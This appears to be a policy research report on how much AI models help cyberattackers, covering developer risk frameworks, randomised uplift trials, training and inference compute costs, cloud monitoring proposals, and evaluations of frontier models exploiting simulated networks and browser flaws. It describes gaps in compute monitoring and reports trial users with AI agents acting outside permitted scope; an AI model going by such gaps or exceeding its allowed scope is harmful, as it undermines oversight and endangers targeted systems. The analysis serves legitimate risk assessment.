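NTIA concluded that the marginal cyber risk from open-weight models "remains unclear" and probably varies with the kind of attack and the attacker's existing abilities. It noted that weaker attackers had been getting free tools for years, so the models might only continue that trend. It expected the largest near-term gains in phishing and other social engineering. This was a fair reading of the evidence in 2024, before AI agents could carry out long attacks.

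The attackers who gain the most from AI may not be the most worrying. A thousand novices who become much better at breaking into small websites could do less damage than one state that becomes slightly better at disabling a power grid.

### How developers and officials define a level that matters

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) defines two levels of cyber capability. A model is "High" if it removes bottlenecks that stop attackers from scaling up, for example by automating whole operations against reasonably well-protected targets, or by automating the discovery and exploitation of vulnerabilities that are useful in real operations. A model is "Critical" if it can find and exploit zero-days (vulnerabilities unknown to the software's maker) of every severity in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out a novel attack on such targets when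 given only the goal. OpenAI requires safeguards before it releases a High model, and while a Critical one is still in development.

OpenAI formally tracks a danger only if it is "net new", meaning that the same attacker could not achieve the same result, at the same scale and cost, with existing tools (for example, those available in 2021) and without frontier AI. This standard is close to total uplift, and because it includes cost, it would cover the cheaper model in the table.

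OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote to comply with California and EU law, is more specific about the attacker. A model in the middle of its three tiers gives "substantial capability uplift to small organizations". The framework also considers much smaller harms, close to SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk, whereas the Preparedness Framework concerns thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. OpenAI adds that the Preparedness Framework does not depend on legal compute thresholds, so the company uses compute to work out which laws apply to a model but judges how dangerous the model is by its capability.

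OpenAI also acts before it has proof. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (August 2026), it announced that it could not rule out the Critical level for its upcoming Astra model. It had rated earlier models High. It paused internal work with Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements. Being unable to rule out a risk level is a sensible reason for a company to take precautions, but it does not establish how much the model helps attackers.

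Google uses both kinds of comparison. Its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) uses total uplift to define "Cyber uplift level 1", which a model reaches if it helps enough with high-impact attacks to cause additional expected harm "at severe scale" relative to a world without generative AI. When Google decides whether to release the model, it also considers which other models are publicly available. If they are similarly capable and have few safeguards, Google reasons that the marginal risk of adding another is probably low.

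In the worked example, Google could find that both models reach the level and still release the larger one, because attackers already have most of its help from the smaller one. That is reasonable for a single release but a problem across an industry. If six developers in turn each release a model that adds 5 points over the previous one, attackers gain 30 points, though no developer made a large difference. A fixed baseline such as 2021 avoids this problem, but nearly every capable model will eventually exceed it, and it will then no longer help anyone choose between models.

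Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has no threshold for cyberattacks. The July version covers two levels of chemical and biological weapons capability, AI systems that might sabotage important work, and automated research. Anthropic says the policy focuses on the most catastrophic risks and leaves other concerns to documents such as its usage policy, so it may still address hacking elsewhere. The omission leaves three leading developers without a common definition of serious cyber help, and none of them gives a number for how much uplift is too much.

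The US government came closest to a common standard for meaningful uplift through the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a Commerce Department agency. NIST's *Request for Comments on AISI's Draft Document* (2025) announced a second draft of guidance on managing the misuse of dual-use foundation models, with a new appendix on cyber misuse. The notice came out on January 15, 2025, five days before Trump revoked the executive order behind it. The draft was not binding, and it covered how developers should manage the risk rather than setting a legal limit on uplift.

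The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, offers more practical guidance. It tells companies to write down a specific attacker, target, method and likely impact, then look for the bottlenecks where AI could provide "meaningful uplift". This is roughly what the formulas require. A claim that a model gives meaningful help is hard to check unless it names the attacker, the task, the alternative and the cost.

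### Trials with and without AI

The most direct way to measure uplift is to give some people a model, withhold it from others and set both groups the same task. If researchers assign people at random, a difference in results is probably due to the model. Most published work on AI and hacking instead tests models working on their own. *Does AI Help Cyber Attackers or Defenders?* (2026), for example, defines help as "autonomous task performance, not an improvement in human performance".

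The largest randomised trial of attack skills is by RAND, a US research institute, for the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models. Between September 2025 and January 2026, 157 people attempted three simulated attacks from beginning to end (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026, *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks*). The tasks involved networks, operating systems, and finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. Half the participants could use AI models, including OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

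Most of the differences were statistically insignificant, meaning chance could easily have produced them. On the easiest attack, AI raised the completion rate by 18 points among novices and by 5 points among participants with a technical background. Almost nobody finished the harder attacks, with or without AI. Among participants who completed a challenge, novices were 2.2 times faster with AI and technical participants were 1.4 times faster, but those differences were also insignificant.

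A statistically insignificant result is not evidence that AI had no effect. If the two skill groups were about equal in size, each comparison involved roughly 39 people with AI and 39 without. The margin of error on the difference in completion rates would then be around plus or minus 20 percentage points, so an observed 18-point gain could be noise, but the true gain could equally be twice as large.

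Novices gained most on the first questions of each attack. Aguirre and colleagues call this "onboarding" uplift, because the model seemed to give people basic skills and the motivation to continue. If this also happens outside the laboratory, models could lead more people to try to become attackers, an effect neither formula measures.

*Script Kiddie Uplift* (Che, Poveda and colleagues) found a clearer effect on smaller tasks. Its 38 novices made 101 attempts at eight tasks, either with code written by mid-2025 models or with only the internet. Those with the code got 0.88 steps further on average (95% confidence interval 0.16 to 1.71), so the gain is probably real but could be tiny. In a second, task-by-task analysis, a participant with the code had an estimated 59% chance of outperforming one without it, where 50% means no difference. That result was not statistically significant, because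 its interval of 46% to 72% includes 50%.

These results went out of date quickly. RAND gave the same challenges to Claude Code, an Anthropic tool that lets a model run commands by itself, using the Sonnet and Opus 4.6 models (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026, *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*). As of April 2026, the agent solved each challenge in under an hour, for less than $20 in total, while participants in the trial had eight hours. The researchers used simple instructions with no meaningful security knowledge and intervened only when a process got stuck. They infer that anybody who can install the tool could now do the same. This is likely, but they did not test it on novices. Models have improved a lot since then. *UK's Hardest AI Hacking Test Doesn't Survive Its First Round* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that by December OpenAI's newest model had beaten the hardest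 cyber range AISI had built.

A trial from November 2026 tested what happens when people work with an agent like this. In *Beyond Automation*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) recruited 40 people and matched them in pairs, mainly by penetration testing experience. They randomly chose one person in each pair to have access to Claude Code running DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, a Chinese model. Everyone then had eight hours to attack a copy of the same simulated network. Experts scored each proven security finding from 1 to 8 points by severity.

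The people with AI averaged 65.95 points, and those without it averaged 26.75. The AI user scored higher in 18 of the 20 pairs, which would happen by chance less than once in a thousand trials. Thirteen of the 20 AI users made findings on the network's internal machines, which were not directly reachable from outside, compared with 3 of the 20 people without AI. This is a difference of 50 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 26 percentage points by a rough calculation that ignores the pairing.

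The agent working alone scored 76, more than the average person using it, but it never got into the internal network. Human guidance seems to have helped it go deeper, even if it didn't produce more findings. Fifteen of the AI users also acted against systems outside the permitted scope, compared with two of the people without AI. This is a serious fault in a legitimate tester but would not matter to a criminal.

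The evidence on who benefits most is mixed. The RAND estimates suggest that novices do, and Che and colleagues found that weaker performers closed 47% of the gap to the best ones on average. Some of that may be regression to the mean, since people who do badly once tend to do better next time whatever tools they have. A contest run by Hack The Box, a company that offers hacking practice, had the opposite result. *Agentic AI boosts elite cyber teams but hinders rookies* (Mitchell, 2026) compares the contest's 120 teams with AI agents to its 958 teams without, and reports large gains for experienced teams and weaker results for less skilled ones. Teams were not randomly assigned to use agents, so the beginners who used them may have differed from those who did not. Differences between the tasks may also explain some of the conflict, because a chatbot can teach a beginner the first steps of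 an easy attack, whereas directing an agent through a hard one takes judgment.

The best performers without AI were still competitive in 2026. A participant without AI had the highest individual score, 158 points, in the trial by Yu and colleagues. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *The best human hacking team still out-solved the best AI team* that teams with AI were faster in Hack The Box benchmarks, but the best human team solved more challenges.

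### What such trials can measure

A randomised trial measures what particular people achieve with particular tools in a fixed time. Real attackers differ from volunteers in ways that could make the uplift larger or smaller. They may have months to practise with a model, and they can choose the easiest victims. They also face defenders who respond, which the RAND challenges did not include, and they risk prison.

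A trial of attackers alone may overstate how much more damage AI would let them do outside the laboratory, because defenders have models too. In *Bridging Expertise Gaps*, Tariq, Singh and colleagues (2025) asked 58 people to detect phishing or intrusions, and found that AI help reduced false alarms in the phishing task and missed attacks in the intrusion task.

Safeguards also affect how much uplift a study finds. The RAND trial measured uplift with safeguards in place. Half of the people with AI had a model refuse a request, and 40% of those people needed three or more follow-ups. Yu and colleagues chose a model that would not often interrupt authorised testing, so their result is closer to what a determined attacker would get from a model with weak safeguards.

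Research on biological weapons gives another reason to be cautious about weak results from 2025. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate on computer-based tasks as those without it (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87). A trial of practical laboratory work with mid-2025 models showed much less benefit. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) found in the transcripts that the models had often given wrong advice, and that 2026 models did better. A lack of hands-on skill was therefore not the only obstacle. Hacking happens almost entirely on computers, so once models give good advice, hackers probably face fewer physical obstacles than novices in a lab.

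These security trials compare people who have AI with people who don't, so they estimate total uplift. None compares models above the compute threshold of 10^26 operations with models below it. The threshold's usefulness depends on the marginal uplift of models above it, which has not been measured in people.

Measuring it would also require a large trial. With the invented success rates from the worked example, a trial would need about 35 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the rise from 5% to 30%, and nearly 1,400 in each group to have the same chance of detecting the rise from 30% to 35%. Matched pairs would reduce those numbers, as would finer measures than pass or fail, such as points or steps completed.

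*REx86* (2025) used the right design on a small scale. Cybersecurity students analysed a malicious program with a small open-weight model, with a version specially trained for the job, or with neither, so the two models can be compared with each other as well as with no model. But the groups had only 18, 16 and 9 students. The study also excluded 17 people for poor earlier work, although weaker performers gained the most in the study by Che and colleagues. Larger trials are possible. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) assembled 527 teams to test an unreleased model's help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. That is still only about 44 teams per group in each of the four fields, which is enough to detect a large total uplift but not a 5-point difference between two good models.

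## How much computing power attackers need, and how much training takes

Attackers have rarely been limited by computing power, because most of a traditional intrusion runs on an ordinary laptop. They are limited by skill or time, and AI models let them use computing power to replace some of that skill and labour. US officials chose a threshold of 10^26 operations in training to identify models that could be used for hacking. But using a model for an attack takes millions of times fewer operations than training one at that threshold, and the attacker seldom has to do the training.

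### What limits an intrusion

*Hacking with AI* (Hamin and Scott, 2024) sorts the 14 steps of MITRE ATT&CK, a standard catalogue of attackers' methods, into five groups. Attackers learn about the target, get in, move through the network while gaining privileges, and then steal or disrupt something. They try to avoid detection throughout.

To find targets, attackers search public records and leaked databases, and run free programs that scan for vulnerable machines. None of this takes much computing power. Researching people takes longer, because a convincing message to an accountant depends on knowing who the accountant is and whom they trust. Hamin and Scott therefore expected language models to help attackers with few resources more than they help experts at this stage.

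Breaking in usually takes just as little computing power. Phishing was the most common way into breached organisations in 2023, according to IBM figures that Hamin and Scott cite, and a phishing email takes almost no computing power to write and send. Guessing passwords is an exception. Attackers who have stolen a database of scrambled passwords can test guesses against it on graphics chips, and more chips let them test more guesses. But each extra random character multiplies the number of possible passwords by about 95, so adding two characters makes the job about 9,000 times harder. Searching for unknown vulnerabilities, or zero-days, can also use a lot of processors, because a common method is to feed a program enormous numbers of malformed inputs and see which ones crash it. Someone skilled then has to work out which crashes matter. Only 11% of the breaches in IBM's figures involved a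 zero-day, so most attackers manage without this search.

Inside the network, the attacker looks for passwords and badly configured machines that lead to more valuable ones. Every network is different, so the attacker is limited more by judgement than by the software, which is small. In June 2023 Hamin and Scott gave four people, three of whom had never written code, some beginners' hacking games to solve with either ChatGPT or web search. ChatGPT quickly supplied single commands but gave confident wrong answers to harder problems, and one participant followed such an answer for more than an hour. By 2026 models were much less limited in this way, and the RAND agents needed almost no guidance. Sperisen and colleagues saw one model use progress that a different model had made earlier, which saved time and money.

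The last stage of an attack often uses other people's computers. Ransomware encrypts files on the victim's own processors, and criminals who can't write it can buy it. Flooding a server with traffic takes many machines, but attackers commonly hijack them, and network capacity matters more than processing power. Data thieves need patience to move large files without anyone noticing.

According to *Sovereign by necessity* (2026), the UK's National Cyber Security Centre judged in March 2026 that attacks by current models tend to be noisy and fairly easy to detect. More computing power might not make these attacks harder to detect, since every additional attempt gives defenders another chance to spot the attacker.

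### What 10^26 operations cost

Training is a different kind of expense. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, convert operations into dollars with a simple formula:

cost = operations ÷ (peak speed × utilisation × 3,600) × price per chip-hour

The Nvidia H100, a common AI chip from 2022, has a peak speed of about 9.89×10^14 operations per second on 16-bit numbers. If a training run achieves 40% of that peak, a good but realistic utilisation, each chip performs roughly 4×10^14 useful operations per second. A run of 10^26 operations would then take about 69 million chip-hours, or 29,000 chips running for 100 days. At $2 per chip-hour, it would cost roughly $140 million.

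Two dollars is now a little low. *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology*, from the chip-industry research firm SemiAnalysis, lists a composite H100 rental price of $2.82 an hour, which would make the run cost about $196 million. Contract prices rose from $1.45–1.95 in October 2025 to $2.10–2.70 the following April, which would have raised the cost of the same run from $100–135 million to $145–190 million. Such changes are a problem for any law that sets its threshold in dollars. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) notes that California's vetoed SB 1047 had a training-cost threshold of $100 million. A developer near that figure could have crossed it because rental prices rose.

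Newer chips cost more per hour but do more work. Nvidia's B200 has a peak of about 2.25×10^15 operations per second on 16-bit numbers. At 40% utilisation and SemiAnalysis's April 2026 price of $3.68, the run would take 31 million chip-hours and cost about $114 million. Posted prices have probably risen since. In November 2026 the median for the newest group of chips was $5.45, according to Sarı, in *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index*, which would raise the bill to about $168 million. (That group mixes the B200 with other chips, including a consumer graphics card, so the figure is rough.)

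The assumed utilisation affects the cost even more than the choice of chip. For Chinese developers using the H800, a version of the H100 with slower memory and connections, Denain and Wu assume 15–35% utilisation in pretraining and a price of $1.50–3.00 an hour. Under those assumptions, 10^26 operations would cost between $120 million and $560 million. They assume even lower utilisation for reinforcement learning, in which the model spends much of its time generating attempts, so a run that uses a lot of reinforcement learning costs more per operation.

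These estimates also assume that the chips are available, but a customer who wanted 29,000 might not get them. SemiAnalysis marked on-demand H100s as sold out from February to April 2026, and its *The Great GPU Shortage* compared looking for them to booking tickets on the last flight out. According to IntuitionLabs, the large clouds charged $6.88–14.24 per chip-hour on demand in September 2026, while specialist providers charged $1.99–6.79. A customer who wanted 29,000 chips would negotiate a much better rate than the large clouds' posted one.

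Renting machines for the final run is only part of the cost of developing a model. Denain and Wu estimate that final runs took 9.6% of OpenAI's spending on research compute in 2024, 12.3% of the Chinese developer Z.ai's and 22.6% of its rival MiniMax's, over periods of about a year. The rest went on experiments, synthetic data and models that the companies never released. At the same ratios, a newcomer with a $140 million final run would spend between $0.6 billion and $1.5 billion on research compute in total. A newcomer who copied known methods could spend less. In an older study, Epoch AI attributed 29–49% of developers' costs to research staff and only 2–6% to energy.

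So almost no criminal group could afford a 10^26 run. MiniMax spent $141 million on research compute in a year, about the price of one such run. For the leading developers, that sum is now small. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* put Anthropic's bill for computing and infrastructure from July to September 2026 at almost $10 billion, or about $140 million every 32 hours.

Biden's interim clause set its cluster threshold at 10^20 operations per second, which is about 100,000 H100s at their 16-bit peak. At 40% utilisation, a cluster of that size would take 29 days to perform 10^26 operations, compared with about 12 days at full theoretical speed. The clause would not apply to the 29,000 chips in the example above, because their combined peak is only 2.9×10^19 operations per second.

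### What running a model costs

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, pieces that average a little less than a word. Many models use only some of their parameters, called active parameters, for each token. Running a model takes about two operations per active parameter per token, one multiplication and one addition. Training takes about six, because the software must also calculate how to adjust each parameter.

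At two operations per parameter per token, a model with 100 billion active parameters performs 6×10^18 operations to process 30 million tokens. The compute threshold is about 17 million times larger. Thirty million tokens is a realistic allowance for a hard task. AISI's *More compute, more capability* describes a simulated corporate network attack that would take a human expert about 20 hours. No model AISI tested could finish it with fewer tokens.

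| Job for a model with 100 billion active parameters | Operations | H100 chip-hours | How many times below the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training on 170 trillion tokens | 10^26 | 69 million | At the threshold |
| Fine-tuning on 1 billion tokens | 6×10^20 | 420 | 170,000 |
| Running over 1 billion tokens | 2×10^20 | 140 | 500,000 |
| Running over 100 million tokens | 2×10^19 | 14 | 5 million |
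| Running over 30 million tokens | 6×10^18 | 4 | 17 million |

All the chip-hours are based on a speed of 4×10^14 useful operations per second. That speed is optimistic for the last three rows, because chips usually run models less efficiently than they train them. But even at a tenth of that speed, the 30-million-token job would cost less than $100 at $2 per chip-hour.

The simple formula leaves out several things, including attention, the part of the calculation in which the model compares each token with the ones before it. Attention takes more computation as the text gets longer. In a hypothetical model with 80 layers, each 8,192 numbers wide, a token that follows 100,000 others needs about 2.6×10^11 additional operations for attention, more than the 2×10^11 in the basic estimate. Some newer designs reduce this a lot.

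Reprocessing earlier text could take more computation than writing new text, because an agent works in steps and the model needs everything that has happened so far at each step. If an agent wrote 30 million new tokens in steps of 1,000, and processed 65,000 tokens of earlier text from scratch each time, it would process about two billion tokens and perform about 4×10^20 operations. Including attention, the total would still be less than 1/100,000 of the threshold.

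That is close to a worst case, because providers can store the results of earlier processing and agents can summarise old text. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) had models replace earlier turns with a summary once the text passed 130,000 tokens. They counted input tokens as well as output and reasoning tokens, so AISI's 30 million probably already includes much of the rereading.

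Failed attempts also use compute. AISI reports that GPT-5.5 succeeded three times in ten on the same range, and at that rate one success takes a little over three attempts on average. Developers don't publish the size of their best models, but if one had a trillion active parameters and used 100 million tokens, the run would take 2×10^20 operations. An attacker would have to repeat it against half a million targets to use as much compute as a training run at the threshold.

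Actual bills are consistent with this. Claude Opus 4.6's best 100-million-token run on AISI's corporate range cost about $80 and took around ten hours, according to Bowley's *AI “Watershed Moment” or expensive pen tester*, which takes the figures from AISI's paper. The run completed 22 of the 32 steps. Bowley extrapolates to roughly $880 for a run by the stronger and more expensive Mythos model. AISI reported that, in a separate exercise, a model found a five-step route to other users' data through a misconfigured system for under £150 in tokens. These prices are for legitimate access and presumably include some contribution to the developer's training costs.

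### How far use can replace training

Since inference takes so little computing power, an attacker with a weaker model might run it for longer, which helps to some extent. In AISI's *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, each doubling of inference compute improved performance by roughly the same amount, with no plateau.

*A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) suggests approximating a model's capability with a weighted sum:

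capability ≈ *a* × log(training compute) + *b* × log(inference compute)

If the two weights were equal, ten times more inference would make up for ten times less training. This trade would be very attractive because inference is much cheaper to scale up. On the optimistic assumptions above, making the 30-million-token job 100 times larger would raise its cost to around $800, whereas making a 10^26 training run ten times larger would cost more than a billion dollars. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) uses illustrative rather than measured figures to describe a capability that needs 10^26 training operations in one design but perhaps only 10^24 in another that tries repeatedly and reasons for longer.

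Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model capability gains*, cite a case where extra inference substituted for a stronger model. A model with only four billion parameters matched OpenAI's much stronger o3-mini by using a method that combined its own attempts. They say this substitution works only "within limits", and they take seriously the objection that the underlying model still determines what extra inference can achieve.

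AISI's results support that objection. With a budget of 2.5 million tokens, one recent model could complete cyber tasks that take a skilled person about 40 minutes, at an 80% success rate. When testers raised the budget to 50 million tokens, it could complete tasks that take about four hours at the same success rate. Older models gained less from the same increase, so training still matters, partly because better training makes each additional token more useful. A regulator also couldn't easily write the weighted sum into law, because inference compute depends on the user and nobody knows it when training ends.

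### Does an attacker have to train a model?

The proposed cloud rule depended on an argument that Commerce never set out. Feldgoise and Dohmen complained that the department described clearly how hackers rent servers, but did not explain why it wanted to monitor the training of models. The most plausible version has three premises:

1. Attackers need capable models if AI is to help them much.
2. To get a capable model, an attacker has to train it.
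3. Cloud providers can see training on that scale.

If all three premises are true, reports from cloud providers would expose attackers while they were still preparing. The first is roughly right for difficult attacks, though a small model can write a phishing email. The second is false for most attackers.

The easiest way to get a capable model is to pay for a subscription. The developer has already spent hundreds of millions of dollars on training, and the attacker pays a few dollars per task. The developer can refuse requests and close accounts, which is a real obstacle, but it can do both without a report about training. Criminals also steal access. Truesec's *Threat Insight* describes groups that take over organisations' accounts with AI companies and resell the access, so the victims pay for the attackers' use of the models.

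With open-weight models, even the developer can't control who uses them. Epoch AI estimates that the best of them were six to seven months behind closed models in cyber capabilities in October 2026, so an attacker who can wait half a year gets a model close to today's best for free. A large model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, fills the memory of about 13 H100 chips. But an attacker can rent two eight-chip servers for about $45 an hour at SemiAnalysis's price, and the order wouldn't look unusual.

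Some attackers will want to adapt a model to their own purposes. Fine-tuning the example model on a billion tokens takes about 420 chip-hours, or $840 at $2 per chip-hour. Distillation is another shortcut, in which a developer trains a smaller or cheaper model on a stronger model's answers. Denain and Wu report that Anthropic has accused MiniMax of extracting over 13 million exchanges from its Claude models for this purpose. The amount of training needed to reach a given level of ability also keeps falling, which makes all these routes easier.

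A weaker version of the second premise still holds. Even if attackers don't train capable models themselves, someone has to, and a model that attackers download in December was in training months earlier. But the argument is then about developers, and a report on training would reveal the source of a tool rather than the person who misuses it.

The third premise is partly true. A provider can hardly overlook a customer who occupies 29,000 chips for 100 days and pays $140 million, although it may not know whether the customer is training one model, training several or serving millions of users. However, Commerce had power only over US providers. Feldgoise and Dohmen pointed out that even those providers' foreign subsidiaries were exempt, and that developers could move to foreign clouds or might split a run between several providers so that none saw it cross the threshold. Developers that own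 their chips don't need a cloud. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) adds that none of the regimes it reviews has an independent technical way to check whether developers disclose their runs or report the right amount of compute.

### Watching training or watching use

Feldgoise and Dohmen suggested looking at deployment instead. They argued that the harm a model does depends largely on how people use it, and that a foreign attacker may well deploy an existing open model. They cited reports that criminals had already used Llama 2, an open-weight model from Meta. They wrote that Commerce could target malicious activity more precisely by identifying where customers run dual-use models on US clouds, if that is technically feasible.

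*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) describes the threat much more realistically than Commerce does, but the monitoring it proposes is hard to do. It proposes that large providers verify the identity of everyone whose use exceeds a set amount of compute, log what they do and refuse unverified users above that amount. An attack that uses four chip-hours, or even four hundred, is invisible among the workloads of a large cloud. A limit high enough to exempt ordinary businesses would also exempt nearly every attacker, and catching a single intrusion would require a limit so low that it applied to anyone who rents a few chips for an afternoon.

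An attacker who searches huge amounts of software for vulnerabilities might be an exception. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* predicts that heavy inference will push users onto cloud infrastructure, where they could face identity checks. Goemans and colleagues doubt that the compute needed for such a search is, or will remain, unusual enough for a provider to notice. They suggest that a provider inspect records only if a spike in compute coincides with an automated warning about content and the customer has no verified legitimate reason for the work. For customers who rent bare machines, automated content warnings might require advances in technology that protects private data during processing. Goemans and colleagues also question whether monitoring on that scale would be legal or commercially viable.

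A company that serves its own model is in a better position, because the requests pass through its systems. Ansari rates twenty ways of monitoring, verifying or enforcing rules on inference and finds that fifteen already have a commercial technical basis. These ratings assume a cooperative company and a user of low or medium capability. Ansari finds none of the twenty adequate against a state that runs the model itself, and fine-tuning can remove the controls inside a model. (A second rater checked only seven of the ratings, and agreed exactly on five.)

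The case for monitoring training is stronger for states, since they are the attackers most able to train their own models. A large state can afford the few hundred million dollars required, and it may not want to send its requests to an American company or depend on weights that others release. If it trained its own model, monitoring of hosted models would miss its activity. But a state that wanted to hide its training would have good reason to use its own chips or train in a friendly country. Reports from US cloud providers would mainly identify foreign companies that were not hiding, though a state might later use some of those companies' models.

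Early warning is the better defence. If a provider reported a 100-day training run within the proposed 15 days, officials would have about 85 days' notice before the run ended, and more before release if further training followed. One report would also cover every later copy of the model, whereas monitoring of use has to succeed separately with each attacker. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) argues that larger training runs generally bring more capability and therefore more risk, and that regulators should update the thresholds and combine them with other measures.

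This kind of notice would be most useful for open-weight models, because nobody can recall them after release. *Sovereign by necessity* describes a joint British and American assessment of the cyber capability of one model, apparently the Chinese open-weight Kimi K3. The two governments' institutes published the assessment on July 23, 2026, a week after the developer, Moonshot AI, presented the model. If officials had known about the training run, they could have prepared their tests and warned defenders in advance. But they would have learned of it through the proposed cloud rule only if Moonshot had trained on a US provider's machines. Commerce's November 2026 rule on remote access now makes it harder for Chinese companies to rent advanced chips at all.

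Feldgoise and Dohmen recommended that Commerce start with the identity checks and delay the reports on AI training until allies had agreed to similar rules. They warned that requiring the reports sooner would give both honest and malicious developers a reason to leave US clouds, so the reports would cover fewer and fewer of the important training runs. That order makes sense because a verified name helps investigators whether a customer used the servers to train a model, run someone else's, or carry out an attack without AI.

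## What tests show about the strongest models' attack skills

Evaluators can test a model's hacking skills directly, whatever its training compute, by giving it practice targets and counting how often it breaks in. By late 2026, the best models could solve nearly all short hacking puzzles, turn many known flaws in real software into working exploits, and take over simulated company networks from start to finish. There is much less published evidence on how they perform against networks with active defenders.

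### Short puzzles

In a capture-the-flag challenge, an evaluator hides a piece of text, the flag, in a system with a deliberate weakness. The model succeeds if it exploits the weakness and retrieves the flag. This is much easier than attacking a company, because the system is certain to have a way in, nobody is watching for intruders, and the task ends as soon as the model has the flag.

AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that an early version of the model solved expert-level puzzles, the hardest of AISI's four levels, 73% of the time. That figure is an average over five attempts at each puzzle, with up to 50 million tokens per attempt. Before April 2025, no model could solve any of the expert-level puzzles. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on April 7, 2026 and gave it only to selected partners.

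AISI also converts its results into a time horizon, the length of task that a model completes 80% of the time, measured by how long a human expert would take. Experts have made timed attempts at just over a third of the puzzles, and AISI uses expert estimates for the rest. With 2.5 million tokens per task, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a horizon of 16 minutes. In November 2025 AISI estimated that horizons were doubling every 8 months, and by February it had revised that to 4.7 months. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then beat both trends, but leaves open whether they started a faster trend or were an isolated jump.

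The puzzles are now too easy to settle that. Only six would take an expert eight hours or more, and the longest would take 12. Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt, even with the 2.5-million-token limit. GPT-5.5 solved five every time, and the sixth too once AISI removed the limit. OpenAI has retired its own capture-the-flag test because recent models score too close to the maximum.

Evasion, the skill an attacker needs most on a defended network, has lagged behind other attack skills. Irregular, an AI security company, gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra 22 short challenges. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports an average success rate of 100% both in simulated network attacks and in finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, but only 52% in evasion, presumably of security tools. OpenAI's previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had scored 51% in evasion, so Astra had barely improved at it despite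 being a much better model.

### How the token budget changes the result

The limit on tokens can affect a score as much as the choice of model. For the best models of mid-2026, AISI found that raising the limit from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens per puzzle increased the time horizon from roughly 2 hours to 14 hours. The 14-hour figure is probably an extrapolation, since the longest puzzle in May took 12 hours, but the higher limit clearly lengthened the time horizon. Models solved about 8% of the puzzles only when they had at least 10 million tokens.

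A model can use extra tokens to make one long attempt, in which it can find its mistakes and try something else, or to make several shorter attempts. Both help in hacking because the model can check its work by testing whether an exploit runs. AISI found that extra tokens soon stopped helping on a test of health advice, where a model gets no such feedback.

Harder tasks also need more tokens. AISI took 78 puzzles and recorded the cheapest successful attempt at each by any of 11 models. The results roughly follow a power law:

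tokens needed ≈ *c* × (expert's time)^*k*, with *k* between about 0.7 and 1

Here *c* is a constant. A task that takes an expert ten times as long needs ten times as many tokens if *k* is 1, and five times as many if *k* is 0.7. A fixed token limit therefore cuts off the longest tasks first, which are the most like a real intrusion. No model finished the 20-hour attack on "The Last Ones", AISI's simulated company network, with fewer than 30 million tokens. An evaluator who stopped every attempt at 10 million would have concluded that no model could take over the network.

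The limit even changes how fast progress appears to be. For models released in the year to mid-2026, the trend in time horizons was about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million, because newer models made better use of the additional tokens. (They did not improve everywhere. On 10–30% of tasks, depending on the test, newer models did worse than their predecessors.)

Evaluators also have to decide how to count repeated attempts. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. A model that succeeds 30% of the time therefore has an 83% chance of succeeding at least once in five attempts. Some benchmarks report the average and others the best of several attempts, so the same model could score 30% or 83%. The best of several is more relevant when an attacker can fail without consequences, and the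 average is more relevant when a network locks intruders out after the first failure.

### Exploiting known flaws in real software

Some tests use puzzles whose authors planted weaknesses for models to find. Others use vulnerabilities that programmers accidentally introduced into software people use. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) separates two skills that this second kind of test measures: discovering a vulnerability and developing an exploit for a known one. An attacker needs both a vulnerability and a working exploit, but can often find the vulnerability in public records.

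ExploitBench tests exploit development on 41 known vulnerabilities in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs the code in web pages. For each one, the model gets the vulnerable source code, a short description of the flaw and the developers' later fix. It earns partial credit for intermediate steps and full credit if it can make V8 run any code it chooses. The test uses V8 alone, not a complete browser, so a full score does not mean that the model could take over someone's computer when they visit a web page.

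Astra scored 100%, even at the lowest reasoning effort that OpenAI tried. But OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), its report on the model's abilities and risks, warns that Astra may have learned about some of these old vulnerabilities in training. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the intended flaw, so it used a different published flaw that it recalled. OpenAI then built a version of the test from 20 vulnerabilities that became public only after Astra's training data ended. Astra again gained control far more often than Sol, with far fewer tokens. It also found and used two vulnerabilities that nobody had reported. Memory therefore can't explain most of its ability.

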